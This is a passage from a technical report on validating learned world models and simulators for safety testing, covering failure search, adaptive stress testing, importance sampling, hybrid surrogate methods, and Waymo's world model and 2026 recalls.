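| 32 | 20.3% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 10.9% |

With 64 tries, BASINLENS and Bayesian optimisation both clearly beat random search. BASINLENS alone succeeded in 18 of the paired runs and Bayesian optimisation alone in 9, a difference that was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.061). BASINLENS probably does have some advantage at 64 tries, because its success rate averaged over 16 different thresholds was 57.2%, compared with 47.4% for Bayesian optimisation (p = 0.004). With fewer tries, Bayesian optimisation was slightly ahead.

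The threshold of 1.60 also makes random search look worse than it was. The worst score in a run averaged 1.572 for BASINLENS and 1.512 for random search, a difference of only 4%. Trying 64 random arrangements would usually have found errors almost as large.

### Checking that the error is real

Error scores are noisy, so the worst ones found in a search are partly due to chance. BASINLENS therefore freezes its list of worst inputs and retests them with fresh random seeds. In a smaller set of 576 arrangements, the 24 selected had an average error of 1.311 on 16 fresh seeds, compared with 1.186 for the task's default start. The errors were repeatable, but only about 11% larger than the default's. Arrangements selected by random search averaged 1.292, though the two sets are not strictly comparable.

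The next test moves one coordinate to an adjacent value to check whether the bad input is an isolated point or part of a larger region. In a set of 3,510 arrangements, Shi and colleagues retested the eight worst inputs and their neighbours, again on fresh seeds. The average score was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. This is the paper's most useful result for safety, because an engineer can exclude a whole region from the model's operating range, while excluding a single point would achieve very little.

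Standard methods sometimes did as well as BASINLENS or better. On a grid with simpler inputs, Bayesian optimisation found one of the worst 2% of inputs in 87.5% of runs and BASINLENS in 86.7%. On a small grid with 431 combinations, random search found one of the worst 5% in 82.8% of runs and BASINLENS in 80.3%, although two variants of BASINLENS reached 96%. In four studies of world models for Atari games, random search or a standard guided search found the largest errors. Shi and colleagues suggest that BASINLENS helps most when an input has several different parts that interact. Water depth, tyre wear and speed would fit that description, but nobody has tested BASINLENS on them.

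Shi and colleagues also measured how much the prediction errors harm planning. They compared two planners that pushed the block, one ranking its plans with the world model and the other with the simulator. They scored progress as 1 if the block reached the goal and as negative if it ended further away than it started.

| Starting arrangements | Progress, plans ranked by the world model | Progress, plans ranked by the simulator | Loss |
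|---|---|---|---|
| Largest prediction errors | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Middling scores | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Using the world model reduced the planner's performance about as much from the middling arrangements as from the worst ones. The comparison is rough because each group had only four arrangements, but it is a good reason to search for the error that matters to the decision. For the wet-road approval, the score should be how far the simulator overestimates deceleration. Trying 64 combinations of speed, water and tread eight times each would take 512 stops on a track. A manufacturer could afford that, but not tests of 12,016 combinations.

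### Letting an adversary choose the disturbances

Searching for another system's failures requires a way to make rare situations happen inside the simulator. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way the system can fail. A search that ignored likelihood could easily produce a crash by making everyone else behave absurdly. For example, an oncoming car could swerve into the lane at the last moment, which no driving system could avoid.

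In the version by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a learning algorithm acts as an adversary. At each time step $t$ it chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. A separate model gives the probability density $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of that disturbance in the current state $s_t$. With $E$ for the set of failure states, the adversary tries to solve

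$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

It learns from a reward at every step:

$$R = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues} \\ R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, such as how close two aircraft came to each other. The miss distance guides the adversary towards a failure before it has found any. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one earns the highest reward.

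Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if a sensor drops out, or if the pedestrian hesitates while the road is slippery. The sensor drops out with probability 1 in 1,000. Hesitation and a slippery road each have a probability of 1 in 20, so if these two are independent, their joint probability is 1 in 400. The adversary's reward is $\ln(1/1{,}000) = -6.9$ for the sensor failure and $2\ln(1/20) = -6.0$ for the combination, so it reports the combination first. A team that tested only one disturbance at a time would miss this combination.

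Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They ran 2,000 search iterations on each of 100 simulated encounters that were likely to become dangerous. The search found near-collisions in 18 of them, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other. In others, the pilot briefly flew the opposite way before obeying. The researchers reported these patterns to the developers, who could then decide which ones to fix.

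For the other 82 encounters, the search could not show whether a near-collision was impossible or just hard to find. Finding no failures in a search is therefore weaker evidence than a proof. The rule of three doesn't apply to such a result either, because the adversary did not choose its cases at random.

The same method can compare two versions of a system by running both at once and searching for situations in which only the new one fails. This would be a useful check before a software update. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to cars and replaced the tree search used for aircraft with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur and took less effort to find them.

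Searching for failures doesn't always require an adversary. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* generated hazardous scenes for its robot tests and filtered them with a language model. The filter kept a scene only if it contained a hazard, judging the danger required both the picture and the instruction, and something was ambiguous, such as which of two bottles to pick up. Such scenes can involve common sense that a miss distance doesn't capture, but they come with no estimate of how likely they are.

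### Turning failures into a failure rate

Lee and colleagues' search found near-collisions in 18% of its encounters. In tests of a later version of ACAS X on about six million simulated encounters, the rate was 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousand times lower. The two figures are compatible because the search was designed to cause near-collisions, while the larger set was meant to resemble ordinary air traffic. The probability density of a single failed run also doesn't give the rate in ordinary traffic. That density was $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one near-collision, but many slightly different runs end the same way.

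Engineers can estimate a rate from deliberately dangerous cases if they know how much they have over-represented them. This is importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ in ordinary use and $q(x)$ the probability with which the engineers sample it. From $N$ simulated cases, the estimated failure probability is

$$\hat P_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

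where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ is the weight, which reduces the influence of a condition that the engineers sampled too often.

Suppose 1 stop in 10,000 is on standing water, but engineers put 500 of their 1,000 simulated stops there. Suppose also that 150 of those 500 end in a collision, and none of the 500 ordinary stops do.

| Condition | Share in use, $p$ | Share in simulation, $q$ | Weight, $p/q$ | Collisions | Contribution to $\hat P_f$ |
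|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing water | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 150 | 0.00003 |
| Ordinary road | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 3 collisions in 100,000 stops, with a standard error of about 8%. Getting the same precision from ordinary random sampling would take nearly six million stops, and a random sample of 1,000 stops would have a 97% chance of containing no collisions.

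But the small standard error is misleading. A single collision on an ordinary road would have added about 2 in 1,000 to the estimate, making it nearly 70 times as large. By the rule of three, the collision rate on ordinary roads could still be as high as 0.6% after 500 stops without a collision. The engineers have measured the risk on standing water fairly well but have learned little about the risk on ordinary roads, so they still need many more ordinary stops or some other evidence.

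The estimate also depends on $p$. If standing water actually occurs in 1 stop in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations would not correct this. If the engineers never sample a condition in which the car fails, so that $q$ is zero there, the estimate omits those collisions, and nothing in the result reveals the omission. The result is also a failure rate in the simulator, so estimating the rate on the road requires evidence from real trials as well.

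### Telling artefacts from real failures

An adversary rewarded for crashes will exploit any simulator error that causes one. This is model exploitation again, with the planner's goal reversed. If a learned simulator sometimes makes a pedestrian appear from nowhere, the search may return many collisions that could not happen in reality. Engineers therefore have to rerun each failure in the real world or in a better simulator before they act on it.

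Replaying the same disturbances can miss a real failure. A small difference in timing can let the car stop just short of the pedestrian, even though slightly different disturbances would cause a crash. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) used a failure found in a simulator that needs little compute as the starting point for a new search in a more accurate one. The new search begins shortly before the crash, when little can go differently. Whenever the adversary causes a failure, the start moves further back, until it reaches the beginning of the run. If the start moves back five times in a row without a failure, the method rejects the original failure as an artefact.

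The tests used a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. In each test, the low-compute simulator differed from the accurate one in one way. The table shows how many simulation steps it took to find a failure with the version of the method that also kept what the adversary had learned in the low-compute simulator.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, starting from the cheap failure | Cheap steps |
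|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter on the noisy position data | 44,800 | 2,750 | 112,000 |

In the last case, the method saved about 42,000 steps in the accurate simulator but used 112,000 in the less accurate one, so it reduces total compute only if a less accurate step takes less than about 38% of the compute of an accurate one. That is easily true when the accurate simulator has to render camera images, but it might not be when the less accurate simulator is a large video model. A rejected failure may also be real rather than an artefact, because the second search may have stopped too early. If the failure would be lethal, it probably deserves a closer look by a person.

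The most convincing check is a real trial with harmless props or a safe distance between people and the machine. *RedVLA* (2026) first confirmed that its robot policies completed three simple tasks more than 90% of the time. The researchers then put a knife on the object the robot was supposed to pick up and stood cups in the robot's path. In ten trials per task, the robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups more than 80% of the time. These failures are not simulator artefacts, but the 80% figure applies only to scenes arranged to be dangerous.

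Reruns catch only false alarms, not the crashes that the simulator misses.

### Hazards that never appear in the model

Searching inside a world model can find a dangerous outcome only if the model sometimes predicts it. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators that researchers use as simulators predict the consequences of dangerous actions. In one example, frozen shrimp go into oil at about 175 °C. In reality, the ice turns to steam, and the oil splashes violently and may catch fire. Several models showed ordinary cooking instead.

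ICAT (Incident-Case-Grounded Adaptive Testing) builds its tests from 350 short records, each listing what triggers an accident, what follows, how to prevent it and where the information came from. Only 42 records come from incident reports, while the other 308 come from safety standards and guidance. Given a setting and a type of robot, the system retrieves the five most relevant records, and a language model adapts them to that setting. An image generator then draws the scene just before the accident. People checked that the images showed the necessary details and rejected more than a third of them.

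The result was 909 cases in homes, laboratories and factories. Each video model received the picture and an instruction describing the dangerous action, but not its consequence. Lai and colleagues collected eight videos per case from each of six models and had three people score every video. They counted the best of the eight videos as a success if the scene stayed correct, the robot carried out the action, and the documented consequence followed with about the right severity.

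| Model | Full success, all 909 cases | Cases with correct scene and action | Consequence shown in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 13.3% | 515 | 23.5% |
| Sora 2 | 7.4% | 387 | 17.3% |
| Wan2.5 | 0% | 330 | 0% |
| SkyReels-V2 | 0% | 283 | 0% |
| WoW | 0% | 242 | 0% |
| HunyuanVideo | 0% | 229 | 0% |

Even a perfect model would not score 100%, because frozen food doesn't start a fire every time. Some clips may have ended too early, and the commercial products have safety filters that could suppress accidents. Sora 2 refused 42% of requests. But the three models that Lai and colleagues ran on their own computers had no such filter, and they never showed the documented consequence in 754 suitable cases. Two other people reviewed the videos that had scored zero for the consequence and found that 92% continued harmlessly and the rest showed another plausible hazard. Three safety experts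 checked 300 of the cases against their sources, and a majority of the experts approved 84% of those cases on every criterion.

The models can draw these accidents. In 200 cases where the instruction also described the consequence, all six models showed it at least 84% of the time. But they usually fail to predict the accident when the instruction describes only the action. Training data with few accidents would explain this, though Lai and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish poor physical prediction from safety training that discourages such images.

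The reason makes little difference to a search. Suppose engineers use one of the models that scored zero to test a cooking robot, and define failure as a fire. Even with a better search algorithm, an adversary could try a million recipes and find no fires, and importance sampling would give a failure rate of zero.

It may help to define failure as the dangerous act instead of the accident. Veo 3.1 showed both the correct scene and the dangerous action in 515 cases, but it also showed the documented consequence in fewer than a quarter of them. A search for frozen food entering hot oil could therefore find cases that a search for fire would miss. Similarly, the robot researchers who used Veo looked for contact with a person's hand, so the model did not have to predict an injury. For a car, engineers could search for any run in which it enters standing water at more than 15 m/s, then measure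 on a track what happens next. This works only for dangers that somebody has already listed, and accident reports are one of the few places to find the others.

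## Dividing the work among learned simulators, physics simulators and real tests

A learned simulator can show that a car drives into standing water, but an engineer needs a track test to find out how the water affects the car. Most safety arguments have to switch from simulation to real tests at some point, because the simulators that easily produce rare events are also the hardest to check.

### What each source is good for

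| Source | What it does well | Where it errs | Each extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator | Realistic camera images, unusual scenes, traffic that behaves like recorded traffic | Events and actions that its data lack, often without visible signs | Cheap once the model exists |
| Physics simulator | Effects of speed, mass and grip, even beyond measured values if the equations still hold | Effects that nobody wrote into it, human behaviour, sensor images | Cheap to run, but people build each scene by hand |
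| Track or laboratory | Real tyres, brakes, sensors and water | Few surfaces, scripted traffic, too few runs for rare failures | Expensive |
| Public roads | Everything at once, including hazards that nobody listed | Rare events seldom come up, and nobody can safely stage them | Expensive, and puts people at risk |

Answering one safety question often takes several of these sources. Whether a car is safe on a flooded road depends on whether it notices the water, decides to stop, and can stop in time, and on what happens if it doesn't. A learned simulator can use thousands of generated floods to test whether the car notices the water and decides to stop, provided that the car's software reacts to generated water as it does to real water. A physics simulator suits the question of whether the car can stop in time, because stopping distance follows from speed, delay and grip, all of which engineers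 can measure. To find out what happens if the car drives into the water, they need to test it on a flooded track, at least until a simulator has reproduced the results of such tests.

Checking each part against reality separately takes far fewer real runs than checking the whole chain in every kind of flood. Engineers still need some runs of the whole chain, because the parts can affect each other. For example, hard braking tips the front of the car down, which changes its cameras' view of the water.

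Combining sources helps only if they are wrong in different cases, so a learned simulator trained on a physics simulator's output is a poor check on that physics simulator.

### Why road miles alone are not enough

Real driving contains no simulation error, but it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that a car causes fewer deaths per mile than the average driver. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than $R$ deaths per mile takes about $3/R$ miles without a death. The RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. In the last few years the rate has been around 1.2, which gives 250 million miles (400 million km). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than eleven years to cover that distance. If the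 cars were exactly as dangerous as the average driver, about three people would die during the test.

A clean record over that distance would show only that the cars are no worse than average. Showing that they are better takes more miles, and the number depends on how much better they are. For an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95% confidence, cars that cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive about 12 billion miles, while cars that cause 80% fewer would need about 525 million.

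Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human average. But Waymo's total is growing, so a large fleet may soon have enough miles to establish its overall death rate.

But the overall rate is also an average. If 1 mile in 100,000 is flooded, 200 million miles include only 2,000 flooded ones. Even if the cars never lost control on those miles, the developer could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate as high as 1.5 losses of control per 1,000 flooded miles. The count also starts again with each software version, unless the developer can show that the update made nothing worse.

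The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it includes rural highways. If human drivers cause only 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles on the streets where the taxi works, the distance the taxi needs to drive doubles to 500 million miles.

Simulated miles are much easier to collect than real ones, but a billion of them without a death would show only that the death rate is low in the simulator. Engineers have two main ways to combine many simulated runs with a few real ones.

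### Running the true model near the failure boundary

Li and Xiu designed their hybrid method for failure probabilities that a surrogate alone may get wrong. It uses the surrogate for the clear cases and what they call the true model for the close ones. In their paper the true model is a simulator that takes a lot of computing. For a learned braking model, it could be a physics simulator or a stop on a track. The method has five steps:

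1. Build a surrogate $\tilde g$ of the margin $g$, which is negative when the system fails.
2. Choose a width $\gamma$ for the band of close cases.
3. Draw a large number of cases at random, in the proportions in which they occur in use.
4. Run the surrogate on every case. If it predicts a margin between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, run the true model as well.
5. Count a failure if the surrogate predicts a margin below $-\gamma$, or if the true model was run and gives a negative margin. Divide by the number of cases.

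With $\gamma = 0$ this is the surrogate on its own, and with a very large $\gamma$ it is the true model on its own. To choose a value in between, note that outside the band the surrogate can misjudge a case only if its error is larger than $\gamma$. The inequality behind Chebyshev's limits how often this can happen. If the surrogate's error is the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of its individual errors, then

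$$P(|g - \tilde g| > \gamma) \le \left(\frac{\text{error}}{\gamma}\right)^p$$

If the estimated failure probability may be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, it is enough to make the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{error}}{\varepsilon^{1/p}}$$

With $p = 2$, the error is the RMS error. If that is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, then $\gamma = 0.001/0.01 = 0.1$. If the margin is measured in metres, a surrogate with an RMS error of 1 mm needs the true model for every stop with a predicted margin within 10 cm of zero.

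The band has to widen as failures get rarer, because the permitted error $\varepsilon$ must shrink with the failure probability. The next table is for cars whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The first column varies because the cars have different average margins. The permitted error is a tenth of the failure probability, and the number of sampled stops is large enough to keep the sampling error to about a tenth of that probability too.

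| Collisions per million stops | Stops sampled | Band (± m), RMS error 1 mm | True-model runs, RMS error 1 mm | Band (± m), RMS error 1 cm | True-model runs, RMS error 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.3 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 34 | 1 | 460 |
| 100 | 1 million | 0.3 | 130 | 3.2 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 1 | 820 | 10 | 7.7 million |
| 1 | 100 million | 3.2 | 76,000 | 32 | 100 million |

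The method saves a lot of work when failures are fairly common. At 100 collisions per million, the better surrogate cuts the number of true-model runs from a million to 130. But each time failures become ten times rarer, the band grows by a factor of about 3.2, and eventually it includes ordinary stops. In the bottom right corner, the band includes every stop, so the surrogate saves no runs.

As Li and Xiu point out, these are worst-case figures, because the inequality allows for a surrogate that is nearly perfect most of the time but occasionally badly wrong. An engineer who knows the surrogate's largest possible error can set $\gamma$ to that value. If no error exceeds 1 cm, the number of true-model runs in the bottom row falls from 100 million to about five. But a learned model may make larger errors than any found in testing.

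Li and Xiu also give a version that needs no $\gamma$. It sorts the cases by how close their predicted margin is to zero and runs the true model on the closest 100, then the next 100, and so on until the estimate settles. In one of their examples, a simple decay equation with a failure probability of 0.36%, good surrogates needed only 200 or 300 true-model runs to match the result of a million. With a mediocre surrogate, the procedure stopped after 1,000 runs because a batch of 100 cases had left the estimate unchanged. The surrogate was still wrong about cases further from zero, and the estimate was off by about 0.25 percentage points, or 70% of the true value. None of their four examples had a failure probability below 0.3%.

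A safety engineer should worry most about errors far from the boundary. The braking simulator that was 20 metres wrong on standing water had an RMS error of 0.22 metres. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the formula requires a band of ±22 metres. If the car's average margin is 8 metres, the true model would have to be run on almost every stop. Because the simulator seems accurate, an engineer might choose a band of ±1 metre. The method would then never recheck a stop on standing water with a predicted margin of 8 metres and a real margin of −12 metres.

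One safeguard is to run the true model on a random sample of the clear cases too. If none of 3,000 sampled cases is misjudged, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 clear cases are misjudged. The safeguard therefore catches common errors but not very rare ones.

### Newer versions of the hybrid method

Li and Xiu's method does not specify how to build the surrogate. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2025) divide a fixed number of true-model runs between building the surrogate and correcting it.

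In the first stage, the method adds runs one at a time near the predicted failure boundary and refits the surrogate. After every ten runs, it recalculates the failure probability from a large random sample of cases. It ends the stage once it has seen a minimum number of failures and two updates in a row have changed the estimate by less than the chance error of that sample. In the second stage, it spends all the remaining runs on the sampled cases that the surrogate is least sure how to classify. If the surrogate gives a case a probability $p$ of failing, its uncertainty is the entropy

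$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is largest at $p = 1/2$. This can lead to a different choice from Li and Xiu's, which looks only at the predicted margin. Take one stop with a predicted margin of 0.5 metres, give or take 0.1, and another with a predicted margin of 2 metres, give or take 2. Li and Xiu's rule would recheck the first stop before the second. But the first has less than a one in a million chance of ending in a collision, while the second has a 16% chance, so the entropy rule rechecks the second.

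Booth and Renganathan compared the methods on four mathematical test functions, with failure probabilities between 10 and 431 per million and budgets of 150 to 600 runs. The two rules usually gave similar results. Where they differed, the entropy rule was more accurate, and its worst results over 30 repetitions were always better. Importance sampling guided by a surrogate was roughly right on average but varied widely between repetitions.

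They then applied the method to a simulation of air flowing around a wing, which takes nearly 30 minutes per run. Two attempts with 500 runs each gave failure probabilities of 337 and 343 per million. Running the simulation on all 2.5 million sampled cases, one after another, would have taken more than 140 years. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the true value, and both attempts could have missed the same small region of failures.

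They also tried training a surrogate on randomly chosen ordinary cases and then improving it with well-chosen ones, but could not get even reasonable results, because the first surrogate was too inaccurate near the failures to guide the search. A world model trained on ordinary driving starts from a similar position. The method also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. This isn't true on a real road, so a single safe stop on a track doesn't show that the case is safe.

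*Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* further reduces the number of true-model runs by fitting a second surrogate inside the band. On a test problem with two inputs and a failure probability of 2.54%, it used 40 true-model runs for the first surrogate and 17 for the second. Over 100 repetitions, its estimates averaged 2.55%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points. Li and Xiu's method averaged 2.68%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points, when limited to the same number of runs. Their method was designed to run the true model on every case in the band, which would have taken 23,133 runs here.

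In a simpler test, the band was too narrow to contain the whole boundary, and an error of 1.6% remained until the researchers widened the band. They noticed the error because they knew the right answer. An engineer working on a real system wouldn't know it, and would have seen a stable estimate with no sign of the problem.

All these methods aim for an accurate estimate, but a certifier would rather have an upper bound on the true failure probability. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) argues that it isn't enough for an estimate to converge as the number of runs grows, because nobody can do enough runs to rely on that. The paper calls for an upper bound that holds after a realistic number of runs and is well under ten times the true value.

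Li and Xiu's formula gives a simple limit of this kind. Apart from sampling error, the true failure probability is at most the hybrid result plus $\varepsilon$. But with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the limit cannot fall below 1 in 10,000, even if the method finds no failures.

The strongest limits that Bousquet reviews rely on known properties of the system. For example, if deeper water never shortens a stop, one safe stop in 4 mm of water shows that stops in shallower water are safe too, other things being equal. Such properties are hard to verify, and a learned model may not have them even where the real system does. Another approach took about 200 runs of the true model on an industrial problem with only two inputs. Bousquet concludes that certifying a failure probability obtained from a surrogate is still difficult.

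### Correcting a simulated average with matched pairs

The second way of combining sources starts from the simulator's average result and corrects it with real runs. Engineers first run the simulator on $N$ cases, where $N$ is large, and average the results $f(x_j)$. They then collect $n$ matched pairs, each with a real result $y_i$ and a simulated result $f(x_i)$ for the same case, and add the average difference:

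$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

For a collision rate, each result is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If the pairs are a random sample from the same mix of cases as the simulated runs, the simulator's error cancels out on average, even when the simulator is poor. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, called the difference estimator.

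In the thousand matched runs on a track, the real car hit the dummy 20 times and the model predicted 12 collisions, so the model's collision rate was 0.8 percentage points too low. If the model simulates a million more stops of the same kind and predicts a collision in 1.1% of them, adding this difference gives a corrected rate of 1.9%.

The correction removes the bias but adds little precision. The real runs alone give a rate of 2.0% with a standard error of 0.44 points. The corrected rate has a standard error of 0.40 points, the same as 1,230 real runs would give, so a million simulated stops added only as much precision as about 230 more real ones. The gain is small because the model disagreed with reality in 16 of the 1,000 pairs, nearly as often as the car collided. If it had disagreed in only two, with one missed collision and one false alarm, the result would have been as precise as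 one from 9,800 real runs. A simulator therefore reduces the number of real tests needed only to the extent that it correctly predicts which runs fail.

The method does not work when the pairs contain no failures. Suppose that the real car collides in 1 stop in 10,000, all on standing water, and that the simulator never predicts these collisions. A million simulated stops give a rate of zero. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 matched pairs contain no collision either. Every difference is then zero, so the correction and the calculated standard error are also zero. The engineers would report a collision rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty.

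If the pairs include one collision, the corrected rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. Over many repetitions, the corrected rates average out to the true rate, but hardly any single one is close to it. If 1,000 pairs show no disagreement, an honest report would use the rule of three and state that the simulator may be wrong in up to 3 stops in 1,000, a limit that the million simulated stops do not lower.

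The problem remains when stopping distance is used instead of the collision count. In the simulator with ten bad tests in 100,000, the average difference due to standing water is 2 mm. Adding 2 mm to every predicted stopping distance corrects the average but leaves the dangerous predictions wrong by 20 metres.

It helps to collect the pairs in conditions where the failures occur. For example, the engineers could make 500 of them on standing water. If the real car collides in 150 of those and the model predicts only 10 collisions, the difference is 28 percentage points. Standing water occurs in 1 stop in 10,000, so this adds 28 collisions per million stops to the simulated rate. As with importance sampling, the engineers need to know beforehand that standing water is a condition to test, and they need its true frequency.

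### Waymo's World Model

Developers of self-driving cars have gone furthest in using generated worlds for safety work. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator for testing its driving software. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data (laser distance measurements) as well as camera images.

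Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. Engineers can alter a scene by changing the car's actions, by moving other road users and traffic signals, or by writing a text description. They can replay a recorded drive to see what would have happened if the car had kept going instead of yielding, and they can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene as the car's sensors would record it. Example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a vehicle driving the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

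Waymo's argument for generating such scenes is that most driving simulators learn only from the developer's own road data, whereas Genie 3 has learned from videos of many things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. The argument is reasonable for appearance, because a model that has learned from many videos of floods can probably draw one well, which helps test whether the car notices the water. The argument is weaker for physics, because a video of a flood rarely shows how deep the water is or how much grip a tyre has in it.

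Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy figures, such as how far generated drives differ from matched real ones, how many real failures the model reproduces, or how often a generated scene contains something impossible. Waymo also doesn't explain there how the simulator calculates the car's own movement in water or on snow. It may have measured all this internally. Waymo does say that scenes made from real footage are the most realistic and factual, which implies that a flood generated from a written description is less so.

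When Google DeepMind released Genie 3 in 2025, its worlds stayed coherent for only a few minutes before objects began to shift or vanish, according to Zhang and colleagues. Waymo says a more efficient version of its own model can run longer scenes at high quality. The time limit matters less for a decision to stop for water, which takes seconds, than for a long negotiation with other traffic.

### Two recalls in 2026

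On 20 April 2026, about ten weeks after the announcement, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It slowed but drove in, and the flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nobody was injured. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo's recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a defect in which the car may slow but not stop on faster roads "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". So the car could detect the flood but responded to it wrongly. In the interim, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. It was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

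The second recall concerned motorway roadworks and covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Some of the cars had driven past ramp closure signs, CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

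In *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, Jacobs lists one incident on 11 April, five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. These thirteen incidents are not independent, because every car in the fleet runs similar software. When one car fails to recognize that a road is closed, the next to arrive will probably fail too, whereas other human drivers don't usually repeat one person's mistake. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software to detect construction zones and respond to them.

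Neither recall shows that the Waymo World Model was at fault. The defect descriptions don't mention a simulator. Blaming the model would require evidence that Waymo had tested the relevant software in it, that the test included a similar flood or closure, and that the model wrongly predicted a safe result. Waymo may never have run such a test, or the simulated car may have driven into the water and someone may have judged that acceptable. A simulator can also predict the water correctly while the rule for when to stop is wrong.

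The recalls do show that a developer can generate a flooded street in simulation without having made its car safe on a real one. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) includes Waymo's claim that its cars have 92% fewer serious-injury crashes. That average could be correct despite the recalls, because floods and closed ramps make up a tiny share of the miles behind it.

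A learned simulator could help repair both faults. Engineers could simulate thousands of flooded roads and closed ramps and find the ones where the new software still fails to stop. They could then repeat some of those scenes on a track, along with some where the simulated car stopped.

### Whether simulation can replace field tests

Developers say they need generated events because real ones are too rare. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the data a company collects on the road limit its traditional simulators, and that the new model lets Waymo explore situations its fleet has never observed. The mileage figures support her claim. Developers can't wait for enough floods to occur, and they should not send cars with passengers into deep water to collect the data.

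Zhang and colleagues accept part of this. They write that simulation is often the only practical way to test rare and dangerous situations at scale. But they want policy to set how much real-world validation a system needs before release, however well it does in simulation. They also want monitoring and incident reports to continue after release, because even strong tests miss some rare conditions. These proposals do not obviously serve Li's commercial interest in World Labs.

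The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Waymo calls simulation one of three pillars of its approach to safety and does not claim in the announcement that simulation replaces road tests. The disagreement is about what a good result in a generated event proves. If the car fails in a generated flood, engineers can repeat the situation on a track to find out whether the failure is real. If it passes, the result is informative only if the model represents floods correctly. Developers most need generated events for situations that no car has recorded, but those results are the hardest to validate because there are no measurements to check the model against.

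Engineers can often partly overcome this difficulty by measuring the parts of an event that nobody has observed as a whole. For example, they can record what lidar returns from standing water in a car park, measure grip at several water depths on a track, and film how drivers behave at real road closures. A generated flood whose parts all match such measurements deserves more trust than one that merely looks right. But the parts may still not combine as they would in reality, and checking this requires some field tests.

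Real tests are often too few to reveal rare failures. A hundred successful stops on a track provide little evidence about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 stops, so a regulator who required only field tests would approve cars without knowing much about how they handle rare events. How much each decision should rely on simulated results depends on what the engineers have measured.

| Role of the learned simulator | Conditions | Flooded-road example |
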